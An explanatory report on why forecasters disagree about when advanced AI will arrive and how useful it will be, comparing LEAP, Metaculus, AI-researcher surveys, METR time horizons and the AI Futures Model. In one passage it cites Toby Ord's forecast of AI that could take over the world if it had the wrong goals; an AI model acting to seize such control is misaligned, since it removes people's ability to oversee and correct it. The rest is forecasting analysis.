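# Why AI experts disagree: when advanced AI will arrive and how useful it will be

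## What are the two questions on which experts differ?

Artificial intelligence (AI) is the field that builds machines to do work that otherwise takes a human mind, such as writing software or proving theorems. AI researchers, economists and professional forecasters disagree about its future, and much of their disagreement is about two questions. The first is when AI will reach given levels of ability. A forecast of this is called an AI timeline, and is best stated as a spread of probabilities over dates. The second is how useful AI will be, meaning how much output, discovery or wider social change it will eventually produce once people use it.

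People often argue about AI policy without saying when they expect advanced AI to arrive or how useful they expect it to be. According to *What Are the Real Questions in AI?*, an essay on the blog Second Thoughts, opponents of AI regulation generally seem to think AI will not matter much in the end, while advocates of safety measures tend to believe it could soon have a massive impact.

Few of the people in this dispute doubt that AI is already powerful. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture about prime numbers that had been unproven since 1859. He found it with Claude, the company's AI model. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that independent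 mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several checking programs. Ten weeks before Alpöge's announcement, OpenAI, a rival company, had announced a solution to the Navier-Stokes problem, which is about the equations of fluid motion. The blog post *Navier-Stokes and Lean* (2026) called the solution "an incredible accomplishment to say the least".

Results on ordinary work are more mixed. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that the best models can now finish software tasks that take a human expert about a working week. But when the research group Epoch AI tried six leading models on tasks from its own staff's work, none met its standard for an employee, as Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* People can accept all of these results and still disagree widely about what will happen in the coming decades.

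### Capability, use and effect

*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report, treats what AI can do, how widely people use it, and what that use changes as separate stages. Public debate tends to run them together. Language models drafted most of the report, and the researchers checked it. In its terms, a capability exists once one system has it, even if that system is used only inside the company that built it. Deployment comes when firms and individuals build the capability into their products and routines. Economists call this spread into ordinary use diffusion. Social transformation begins when productivity, employment or the balance of power between states measurably shifts.

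Decades can separate the stages. In American manufacturing, sector-wide productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after factories first adopted it. But the chatbot ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch, because using it didn't require rewiring buildings. Sarma and colleagues warn against assuming that the old lags will hold, and add that sufficiently capable AI might speed its own deployment. In their example, a computer scientist who predicts human-level AI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 seem to disagree, but both may be right because they are predicting different stages.

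A forecast of AI's effect therefore combines all three stages. To estimate the chance that AI doubles a country's growth rate by 2040, a forecaster needs the probability that capable enough AI exists in time, the probability that firms adopt it widely if it does, and the probability that growth doubles if they adopt it. Suppose one person puts these at 90%, 50% and 40%, and another at 30%, 80% and 75%. Both sets multiply to 18%, so the two people would publish the same forecast even though the first thinks capable AI is very likely to exist in time and the second thinks it unlikely.

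Even where the technology works, it may not bring the expected benefits. The Forecasting Research Institute runs the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a monthly survey of AI scientists, economists, other specialists and superforecasters (people with a measured record of unusually accurate forecasts). In the Institute's *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, many panellists doubted that AI-discovered treatments would do much in the near term to reduce deaths from tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria. They pointed to poverty and inadequate health systems, which a new drug does not fix.

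### Levels of capability

"Artificial general intelligence" (AGI) usually means AI that matches skilled people at nearly all mental work, but forecasters define it differently. OpenAI's charter refers to most economically valuable work. LEAP's definition, in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), is much more exact. Even so, the main text sets the bar at a 90th-percentile worker, while a footnote sets it higher, at beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical tasks.

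Other forecasters prefer narrower or higher milestones. Several of the milestones below come from the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, and its later updates.

| Level | What the AI must be able to do |
|---|---|
| Automated coder | Code so well that the leading AI company would sooner fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding |
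| Superhuman AI researcher | Carry out all the software side of AI research, leaving human researchers with nothing to add |
| AGI, as LEAP defines it | Outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour |
| Superintelligence | Beat the best humans at virtually all mental tasks, by twice the margin that separates the best humans from the median professional |
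| Full automation | Do every job better and more cheaply than people, physical work included |

Forecasters often define "transformative AI", another common term, as AI that makes the economy grow ten times faster, so anyone who gives a date for it is also assuming something about how widely AI will be adopted and what effect it will have.

Two people can give dates for AGI that are decades apart only because they define it differently. For example, two engineers might make identical forecasts: AI takes over all coding in 2029, matches professionals at desk work in 2034, and with the help of robots becomes a better plumber and surgeon than any human in 2055. Asked when AGI will arrive, the engineer who defines it by desk work would answer 2034, while the one whose definition includes plumbing would answer 2055.

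*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024) reports a large survey that asked AI researchers in 2023 when machines would be able to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The 1,714 answers, pooled, gave a 50% chance by 2047. A second question asked when machines could do the same for every occupation, and its 774 answers gave a 50% chance by 2116. An occupation is roughly a bundle of tasks, so the two dates should be close together, and Grace and colleagues do not know why they are 69 years apart. One possible reason is that respondents to the second question first had to think about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver. Some of them may also have imagined actual adoption, although both questions included the instruction "Think feasibility, not adoption". Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they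 describe the later date as requiring economic deployment.

The form of the question also affected the answers. Grace and colleagues found that the 50% date for machines that can do every task was 17 years away when they named a probability and asked for the year, but 34 years away when they named a year and asked for the probability. These 2023 forecasts are out of date, but the gaps are a reason to read the exact question before comparing any two dates.

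### Time horizon

Because "human-level" is hard to define, many forecasters follow a measure called the time horizon. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*. They measure a task's difficulty by how long a skilled person needs for it, and an AI's time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

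METR pays experienced programmers and other specialists to attempt each task, and averages the times of those who succeed. Its staff then run an AI on the same tasks, six times each, and fit a curve to the results. If t is the human time for a task, the curve has the form

p(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^b)

where p is the AI's chance of success and b sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. At t = h the chance is exactly one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. An 80% horizon is always shorter: with b equal to 1, it is a quarter of h.

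METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that a two-hour horizon refers to how long tasks take people, not how long an AI can run unattended. AI agents usually finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people. An AI with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on two-hour tasks overall, but its success rate varies from task to task. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5, whose horizon was about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A thousand one-hour problems do not count as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could split them.

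The most important limitation for economic forecasts is that the tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have clear instructions and a score that a computer can assign. METR compares the human times to those of a new hire or freelance contractor unfamiliar with the project. An eight-hour horizon would therefore not mean that AI can do an experienced employee's working day, much of which involves dealing with other people and relying on unwritten knowledge.

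The measure also has statistical weaknesses. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) reanalysed results for 26 AIs on 228 tasks and found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI. An AI whose horizon grows from 3 minutes to 30 has therefore improved much less than one whose horizon grows from 30 minutes to five hours, though both have gained a factor of ten. There were also too few long tasks. When METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for one model in early 2026, the 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 hours to 66, as Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*. METR has since added much longer tasks, but the title of its November report, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), still describes capabilities as "getting harder to measure". Nobody knows how to convert hours into milestones, either.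 The AI Futures Project wrote in its 2026 update that it is unclear what horizon would correspond to an automated coder, or whether any finite horizon would.

### Measures of usefulness

Economists usually start with gross domestic product (GDP), the value of the goods and services a country produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. Differences in its growth rate compound over time. An economy that grows at a yearly rate g doubles in ln 2 / ln(1 + g) years. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, a survey by Karger and colleagues (2026), reports a median forecast of 2.5% a year for the United States, which would double the economy in about 28 years. At 5%, doubling takes 14 years. At 30%, the rate economists mean by explosive growth, it takes a little over two and a half. After 25 years, an economy growing at 2.5% would be not quite twice its original size, and one growing at 30% would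 be about 700 times its original size.

Total factor productivity (TFP) is output per combined unit of labour and capital. An economy can grow without any gain in TFP, simply by building more. If capital earns a third of national income and data-centre construction makes the capital stock grow three percentage points faster, GDP growth rises by about one point. A forecaster who expects AI to make each worker and machine produce more should look for that effect in TFP. Morningstar's *AI Isn't the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* lists TFP among the outcomes that Karger and colleagues asked about, along with unemployment, wealth inequality and labour's share of income, any of which could change a lot while GDP barely changed.

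Some benefits barely enter GDP, such as free medical or legal advice from a chatbot, because the user buys nothing. To value them, economists ask how much someone would have to be paid to give up a service for a while. LEAP's experts forecast that an experiment of this kind would find an average of about $450 a month, or $5,400 a year, for American adults who use chatbots in 2026. They noted that a minority of heavy users pulls this average up. Experiments in 2019 put the value of search engines at about $17,530 a year and email at $8,414, though by somewhat different methods.

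Scientific discovery is even harder to value in money. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis would be a great event in mathematics but may never show up in any national account, whereas a modest improvement in batteries could be worth billions. Other measures of welfare don't move together either. LEAP's median expert expects Americans to live ten years longer in 2100 if AI progress is rapid than if it is slow, but the panel expects people's average rating of their own lives, worldwide, to stay almost flat however fast AI progresses.

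To cover all of this with a single number, forecasters have borrowed the Technological Richter Scale from the statistician Nate Silver's book *On the Edge*, which Zvi Mowshowitz quotes at length in *AI and the Technological Richter Scale*. The scale runs from 1, a half-formed thought in the shower, to 10, a technology that begins a new epoch for the planet. Post-it notes are at the bottom of level 6. Credit cards and social media are at 7, cars, electricity and the internet at 8, and fire, agriculture and the printing press at 9. The scale is logarithmic, like the one for earthquakes, so each level has ten times the impact of the one below, and inventions at that level are about ten times rarer.

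Where an invention belongs on the scale is a matter of judgement, and Mowshowitz strongly objects to Silver's placing blockchain in the 7s. In spring 2026 LEAP's experts gave AI, on average, a 35% chance of reaching level 8 by 2040, 24% for level 9 and 11% for level 10. Because the scale is logarithmic, a 10, taken literally, has a hundred times the impact of an 8. About four-fifths of the impact these experts expect therefore comes from level 10, the least likely of the three.

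### The two questions as a chart

The two questions form the axes of a chart. The horizontal axis is the date at which AI reaches one stated level of capability, such as AGI as LEAP defines it. The vertical axis is the value AI eventually produces, assuming it has reached that level.

| | AGI arrives soon | AGI arrives late |
|---|---|---|
| **Very large value** | Growth and discovery speed up within the working lives of today's adults | Decades of familiar progress, then a change on the scale of agriculture or beyond |
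| **Modest value** | Machines match professionals at desk work within years, and the economy grows at something like its usual pace | AI improves slowly and adds to living standards about as much as other good technologies have |

Without the assumption built into the vertical axis, the chart would mix up timing and usefulness, as LEAP's question about AI's level on the Richter scale by 2040 does. Someone who answers 7 may think that AGI will have little effect, or that it will transform everything in 2060. The chart also has no axis for the speed of adoption. Someone who expects slow adoption would look like a sceptic on a chart of value in 2040, but might not on a chart of eventual value.

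Careful forecasters spread their probability across such a chart instead of choosing a single point. Grace and colleagues surveyed AI researchers in 2023, and the pooled answers gave a 10% chance that machines would be able to do every task by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. Those two dates alone span most of the chart's width.

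## When do informed forecasters expect AI to reach given levels of capability?

Published dates for AGI now range from this year to the second half of the century, and LEAP's are towards the late end. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked the LEAP panel about AGI, which LEAP defines as AI that beats strong professionals in every desk job at a limited cost. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it does arrive by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, and their median date was 2047.

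The dates 2050 and 2047 leave out the one-in-five chance that AGI doesn't arrive this century. When that chance is included, the experts' answers imply a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% (half of 80%) by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance doesn't reach 50% until the late 2050s. These figures are approximate because the median answers to the two parts of the question may not come from the same people.

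LEAP counts AGI as having arrived once more than half of its panellists agree that it exists, so each panellist has to predict their colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. Someone who expects AI to meet the written criteria in 2035, but expects the panel to argue about it until 2040, should answer 2040. A majority could also agree before AI meets the criteria, if panellists ignored them and went by general impression. Questions about a panel's future opinion are also easy to misreport. The Forecasting Research Institute had to correct an error about one such question in its *Introducing LEAP*.

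The same panel gave much earlier dates for programming. The median expert expects that by 2030 AI will succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours or more. The median superforecaster said 2028, and the median member of the public said 2037. The typical expert expects about twenty years to pass between AI that can usually do a day's programming and AI that beats strong professionals in every desk job. The programming forecast may already be too cautious. When the survey opened, AI could succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours, and the median expert expected that to rise to 3.4 hours by the end of the year. Before the survey closed, METR had measured 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

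### Forecasts of AGI before 2030

*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), published on 10 November 2026 by members of the AI Futures Project, gives far earlier dates. All of the forecasters think a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027. By their definition, this is roughly when a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the world's best human researchers without AI. Human researchers could still contribute at that point. The forecasters also give a 35% to 65% chance that AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks, and able to automate all white-collar work, will arrive before 2028. The main reason for these dates was METR's estimate that Anthropic is now making AI progress about twice as fast as it used to.

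Differences in definition do not explain the gap between these dates and LEAP's. Lifland and colleagues think AI is about as likely as not to beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028. Such AI would easily meet LEAP's standard of ability, yet LEAP's answers imply only a 20% chance of meeting that lower standard by 2039. LEAP also requires that the AI be on sale and cheap enough, and that the panel agree that it exists. These conditions could delay LEAP's date, but they seem more likely to add years than decades.

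The forecasts also differ in what they assume about policy. Members of the AI Futures Project decided in August that their dates would assume progress as fast as is technically feasible. Until then they had not settled whether to allow for a deliberate slowdown, such as one imposed by a government. LEAP's question doesn't include this assumption, so a panellist who expects strict regulation should give a later date. The six months between the two sets of forecasts matter less than they might seem to, because Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the AI Futures Project with the shortest timelines, already gave even odds in August of a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. LEAP's panellists may also have changed their forecasts since May. Still, most of the gap looks like real disagreement about how fast the technology will improve. Sarma and colleagues likewise conclude that definitions account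 for only part of the disagreement over AGI, since people with similar training, in the same organisations and with the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

Leaders of the large AI companies also give early dates, but they use looser definitions. Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, told *The Wall Street Journal Magazine* that AGI could arrive by 2028 or perhaps 2029, according to *Demis Hassabis prévoit l'arrivée de l'AGI dès 2028* (24matins, 2026). *'It's Soon'* (Kanchwala, 2026) reports that by AGI he means human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities. A system could meet that definition and still fall well short of LEAP's standard, which requires AI to outperform humans in every desk occupation and limits its cost.

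Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, said in January 2025 that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" would most likely come in 2026 or 2027. A month later he added that something of the kind would almost certainly exist by 2030. The philosopher Toby Ord quotes both statements in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*. The statements are nearly two years old, and 2026 is almost over.

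OpenAI has gone further and suggested that AGI may already be here. Fried (2026), in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, reports that its executives thought the release of GPT-6 Astra in September could mark AGI's arrival. Greg Brockman, the company's president, said it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". But Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, notes that he also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing". Asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring AGI achieved, Brockman described the term as a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler concludes that it has become a marketing term. We can infer little from Brockman's remark about whether LEAP's dates are too late, because he did not say which jobs the model could do. A later version, GPT-6.2 Astra, was among the models that fell short in Epoch AI's trial.

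It is hard to know how much weight to give company leaders' forecasts. They see unreleased models before outsiders do, but they also raise money based on what they expect those models to do.

### Metaculus and the early 2030s

Metaculus, a website that pools forecasts from volunteers, has given dates between these extremes. Early in 2026, its estimate based on about 1,800 forecasters was that the first "general AI system" would arrive in August 2032, according to a copy of its page on Longterm Wiki. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) lists Metaculus's February estimate as July 2033, and February 2028 for a "weakly general" system that has to meet easier criteria. All of these estimates are older than the mathematical results of autumn 2026.

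To meet the harder question's definition, a system must pass an adversarial Turing test, in which a human asks questions designed to expose it as a machine. It must also be able to assemble a model car from instructions, show expertise in many fields and explain its own actions, according to The Decoder's *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026* (2023). LEAP's definition leaves out physical work, so Metaculus's is more demanding in that respect. But Metaculus's is much less demanding in other respects, because a system could meet it at any price and without being a better lawyer or accountant than most professionals. A person could therefore consistently accept both 2033 for Metaculus's system and 2050 for LEAP's.

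### How the wording changes the dates

Forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. The clearest evidence is Grace and colleagues' October 2023 survey of 2,778 AI researchers, which gave a date of 2047 for machines that can do every task ("high-level machine intelligence") and 2116 for machines that can do every occupation ("full automation of labour"). The two dates were also more than sixty years apart in the group's 2016 and 2022 surveys.

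Besides the word "occupation", the questions differed in what came before them and what they told respondents to assume. Before the question about all occupations, respondents answered questions about particular jobs, then had to think of a job that would be among the last that machines could fully take over and say when that would happen. People who have just dated the hardest job they can think of will probably give a late date for all jobs. Only the question about tasks told respondents to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

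Answers to another question in the survey support the earlier date. Respondents estimated how far their own area of AI had come towards human-level performance during their time in it. When Grace and colleagues projected that pace forward, assuming no acceleration, the median area reached human level in 19 years. This is close to the 24 years respondents gave for every task and far from the 93 years they gave for every occupation.

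The form of the question changed the answers even when the milestone was the same. Half of the respondents were given three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and named a year for each. The other half were given three future dates, usually 10, 20 and 50 years away, and named a probability for each. The 17-year and 34-year answers for when AI could do every task came from these two halves, and correspond to about 2040 and about 2057. The published date of 2047 combines the two.

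Sarma and colleagues estimate that such effects usually amount to 10 to 15 years. If LEAP's dates were off by 15 years, its experts' forecast of 2050 could become 2035 or 2065. That difference would matter to anyone making plans, but even the earlier date would not be close to the AI Futures Project's forecast.

In a newer survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, from December 2024, the median respondent did not expect AI to solve an unsolved problem such as one of the Millennium Prize problems in mathematics until about 2054, according to Todd (2026) in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. OpenAI announced its solution to one of those problems, Navier-Stokes, 21 months after the survey.

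### Disagreement between people and uncertainty within one person

A survey can produce a wide range of dates because the respondents disagree with one another or because each of them is very unsure. LEAP's range of 2039 to 2065 mostly reflects how unsure a typical expert is. An expert who gave exactly those dates would see a one-in-two chance that AGI, if it comes this century, arrives outside those 26 years.

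Statisticians can separate disagreement among forecasters from each forecaster's own uncertainty, because the variance of a group's pooled forecast equals the average of the members' own variances plus the variance of their mean dates. Suppose two people expect AGI ten years apart, each with a standard deviation of five years. Each forecast has a variance of 25, and their disagreement adds another 25 because each date is five years from the midpoint. Half of the total variance would remain even if they agreed on a central date. In *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, Bazir gives almost the same split for LEAP's early forecasts on a range of AI questions, with 51% of the variance due to disagreement among experts.

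Some of the disagreement is related to where researchers studied, for reasons that aren't obviously about AI itself. In all three surveys by Grace and colleagues, researchers who took their first degree in Asia expected machines to do every task significantly sooner than those who took theirs in North America.

Ord thinks the usual debate between "short" and "long" timelines is a mistake, and that most people should have broad timelines. One reason he gives in his Forethought essay is that intelligent, well-informed people disagree so much. Anyone who confines AGI's arrival to a few years has to believe that equally capable people with other views are very unlikely to be right. Many of those people also come from other fields, with evidence and rules of thumb that no single person is in a good position to judge.

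His other reason is that the forecasters on each side are very uncertain. When Ord wrote, earlier in 2026, Kokotajlo's single most likely year for AI that matches top human experts at virtually all mental work was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance that it would exist by then. His median was 2030, and he left a 10% chance that it would take more than about 25 years. The most likely year is earlier than the median because such AI cannot arrive in the past but could be delayed for a very long time, which gives the forecast a long tail on one side.

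Ord also compares 2023 forecasts by Kokotajlo, Ajeya Cotra and the economic researcher Ege Erdil of when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but their probability curves had the same lopsided shape and overlapped a lot. Ord suggests that averaging the three is a reasonable approach. His own median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away. He is forecasting AI that could take over the world if it had the wrong goals and that doubles the rate of scientific and technological progress, so his date depends partly on AI's effects as well as its abilities.

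If Ord is right, some people who argue about timelines don't actually disagree. One person warns that AGI could come within three years, because even a modest chance of that would matter enormously. Another replies that ten to 20 years is more likely. Both statements are true under Ord's own forecast. This is hard to see when a forecast is published as a single year, such as 2030, and most people take that year as a firm prediction.

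The argument from disagreement applies only between people who are equally well placed to judge. Someone with better evidence has good reason to be more confident, and Lifland and colleagues became more confident in November because they thought METR's estimate was such evidence. Averaging also makes sense only when everyone has forecast the same event. Combining forecasts of LEAP's AGI with forecasts of Metaculus's general AI system would produce a broad range partly because their definitions differ.

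Some dates are more reasonable than others, even under a broad forecast. Ord gives about a one-in-five chance of transformative AI within five years, and compares a minister who ignores that chance to a mayor who ignores a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year. Even Lifland and colleagues, whose dates are among the earliest, give at least a 35% chance that AI better than top experts at virtually everything will not exist before 2028. In August, Brendan Halstead, one of the group, gave a 20% chance that even an automated coder would not exist by January 2035.

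### Forecasts and what they are forecasts of

Hardly any two of these groups or people have forecast the same event.

| What the forecast is of | Who made it, and when | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| AGI, with no exact definition | Greg Brockman of OpenAI, September 2026 | Arguably here already |
| AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things | Dario Amodei of Anthropic, January 2025 | Most likely 2026 or 2027 |
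| AI researchers that a company would choose over the best human researchers without AI | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | Probably 2027, if nobody deliberately slows progress |
| AI better than top human experts at virtually all tasks | Lifland and colleagues, November 2026 | 35% to 65% before 2028, on the same assumption |
| Human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, October 2026 | 2028 or 2029 |
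| 80% success on software tasks that take a person eight hours or more | LEAP, April and May 2026 | Median 2030 (experts), 2028 (superforecasters) |
| Automated coder | Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August 2026 | 60% by January 2030, 80% by January 2035, at the fastest feasible pace |
| A general AI system that passes an adversarial Turing test and can build a model car | Metaculus, early 2026 | August 2032 or July 2033, depending on the day |
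| AI that could take over the world and doubles the rate of scientific progress | Toby Ord, 2026 | Median 2038; 80% interval from three to 100 years away |
| Most LEAP panellists agreeing that AGI exists | LEAP, April and May 2026 | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 (experts), 2047 (superforecasters) |
| Machines able to do every task better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 | 50% by 2047 |
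| Machines able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | AI researchers, October 2023 | 50% by 2116 |

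## Why do people who see the same progress expect different dates?

Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project expects superintelligence in 2027. Ege Erdil, now a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median date of 2040 for full automation. They debated on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast in November 2026, and Patel notes in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026) that they agreed on much more than he had expected.

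Forecasters like these two disagree about what recent progress implies for the next few years. Much of their disagreement is about four questions: whether AI's time horizon will keep growing as fast as it has, how well benchmark results predict success at real work, whether AI that does AI research will speed up progress, and whether the abilities AI still lacks require new ideas.

### Extrapolating the time horizon

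A simple way to get a date is to extend METR's trend. If the horizon is h hours today and doubles every D months, it reaches H hours in

D × log₂(H/h) months.

In May 2026 METR's 80% horizon for Mythos Preview was about three hours. From there, a working month of 167 hours is 5.8 doublings away and a working year of 2,000 hours is 9.4. If the horizon doubles every four months, it reaches a working month in just under two years and a working year in a little over three. If it doubles every seven months, it takes nearly three and a half years to reach a working month and five and a half to reach a working year.

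When METR (2026) enlarged its task set in January, it estimated a doubling time of 196.5 days since 2019, but only 130.8 days since 2023. The table below applies these two rates to three starting points. The March figures come from METR's Frontier Risk Report, as summarised in Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. The November figure of 40 hours is the working week that Faisal reports, originally from METR's update by Kinniment and colleagues. The table treats it as a 50% horizon.

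| Starting horizon | A working month | A working year |
|---|---|---|
| 3.1 hours at 80% success (May 2026) | Mid-2028 to mid-2029 | Autumn 2029 to spring 2031 |
| 12 hours at 50% success (March 2026) | Mid-2027 to spring 2028 | Late 2028 to early 2030 |
| 40 hours at 50% success (November 2026) | Summer 2027 to the end of 2027 | Late 2028 to late 2029 |

Requiring 80% success instead of 50% delays each date by roughly a year. All the dates depend on the doubling time staying constant and being the same at both success rates. They are also dates for reaching a score on software tasks, so turning them into dates for AGI takes further assumptions.

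METR found that exponential growth, which has a constant doubling time, fit the data from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a fixed date. This doesn't rule out a later slowdown, because growth that eventually levels off also looks exponential at first. METR warns that small differences in the early data can produce very different estimates of where growth will level off.

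One reason to expect a slowdown is that the rapid growth in reinforcement learning may not last. In this kind of training, a model practises tasks and gets a reward when it succeeds. Companies used little computing power for it at first, so for a while they could increase that amount much faster than their total computing power. The blog post *METR Time Horizons*, written in early 2026, estimated that the horizon was growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. It predicted a return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing power. Even so, its median forecast for AGI was only three years away.

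Others think each doubling will be easier than the last, because a two-year project requires few skills that a one-year project doesn't. If every doubling takes four months, AI gets from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year in 38 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before, AI gets there in 25 months and passes every horizon, however long, within 40. If each later doubling takes 10% more time instead, getting to a working year takes 58 months. The measurements so far are too noisy to rule out either a speedup or a slowdown.

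If the measured horizon is wrong by a factor of two, each date moves by only one doubling time. In March, METR (2026) examined how much its figures depended on its methods. For Claude Opus 4.6, then the top model, leaving out the publicly available tasks cut the 50% horizon from 12 hours to just over seven. Correcting for noise in the human times might cut the best models' horizons by about 30%, though METR could not rule out a cut of anywhere from zero to 60%. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a later reanalysis, found that a systematic error in the human times could move horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction while changing the doubling time by less than 10%.

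The choice of tasks has a larger effect on the trend. The doubling time since 2023 was 165 days on METR's old task set and 131 days on the new one. Going from three-hour tasks to tasks that take a working year requires 9.4 doublings, so the difference adds up to almost 11 months. METR also had human completion times for only five of the 31 long tasks in the new set, and relied on estimates for the rest.

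Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between tasks that take people two minutes and tasks that take them 30. This is a reason to distrust the faster trend in particular, because part of the growth since 2023 was within that range. Above 30 minutes, however, he found that difficulty rises steadily each time the task length doubles, as an extrapolation requires.

People also disagree about how long a horizon is enough. According to AI Productivity, the researcher Ajeya Cotra predicted horizons of more than 100 hours by the end of 2026, but added that at that length "the whole concept of time horizon starts to break down". A month-long software project usually consists of dozens of smaller tasks, many of which AI agents could do in parallel. If someone can divide up the work well, a horizon of a few days might be enough to automate most of it. But research projects are difficult to divide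 up, and often nobody knows the later steps until the earlier ones have failed. METR's long tasks are supposed to be like this, with each fix revealing a new problem.

### How the AI Futures Model produces a date

The AI Futures Model also starts from trends like these, but it includes the effect of AI on the speed of AI research. It gets to a date in four steps:

1. It expresses AI capability as "effective compute", the computing power that went into training the leading AI, scaled up to reflect better training methods. It also converts this into a score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks. In August 2026 the leading score was 161 and was rising by about 15 points a year.
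2. The forecaster estimates how much effective compute an automated coder would require.
3. The model simulates progress up to that point and beyond it. AI adds to the labour of human programmers and gets better at choosing experiments, which speeds up the discovery of better training methods. Those methods raise effective compute, and AI improves again.
4. The simulation runs many times with different values for the uncertain quantities, which gives a spread of dates. Each forecaster then adjusts the spread by judgement.

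The original version based the estimate in step 2 on time horizons. Because nobody knows what horizon an automated coder needs, or whether the doublings will speed up, two people could put the same data into the model and get very different dates. The August 2026 revision added two other methods, and each forecaster now decides how much weight to give each of the three.

Its makers prefer an alternative called coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at the leading AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no speed-up, so the simplest version of the method assumes that uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo's median estimates were a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months for uplift minus 1, and an uplift of 20 for an automated coder. Uplift then goes from 2 to 3, 5, 9 and 17, and reaches 20 after 4.2 doublings, or 21 months. Counting from August 2026,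 that is about May 2028.

The result depends heavily on today's uplift, which is hard to measure. A METR study of software developers found an uplift of 1.04 to 1.2, although METR thought this was too low because people who expected AI to help were less willing to take part. When Anthropic surveyed its own staff in April, their average answer was 4. If Kokotajlo's other numbers are kept the same, an uplift of 1.2 today gives 33 months until an automated coder, and an uplift of 4 gives 13 months.

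The other new method uses revenue. The leading AI developer's yearly revenue has grown about tenfold for every 15 points on the ECI, and the forecaster guesses how much revenue a company would have when it first built an automated coder. For the period after the automated coder is built, the revision also counts the time companies need to train a new model before they can benefit from a better training method. The earlier version ignored this delay, and including it makes a very fast explosion less likely.

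Kokotajlo became more confident because all three methods gave him nearly the same date. Their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because he guessed the key numbers for all three, and the model's makers acknowledge that they may have leaned unconsciously towards their existing views. They also adjust the model's results for its possible mistakes. Eli Lifland pushes his dates later to account for unknown errors and shortages of training data. Brendan Halstead lowered the chance of an automated coder by January 2030 from the model's 70% to 60%.

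### Benchmark results and real work

An extrapolated test score is only useful if it predicts what AI can do at work. METR found in its original paper on time horizons that AI does worse on messier tasks, and in follow-up research that AI's performance drops substantially when people judge the whole result instead of relying on automatic tests. For example, code can pass every test and still be so badly organised that no colleague would accept it.

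The futurist and novelist Ramez Naam thinks the gap between AI's benchmark scores and its performance in real work is enormous. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how well AI performs in their own research work. It compares 80% horizons, the length of task that AI can complete with 80% reliability. For the same models, the horizon implied by benchmark scores is 33 times the one OpenAI observed and 41 times the one Google observed. For the best models of 1 September, Naam reconstructs a benchmark horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's. Those ratios imply horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine at Google.

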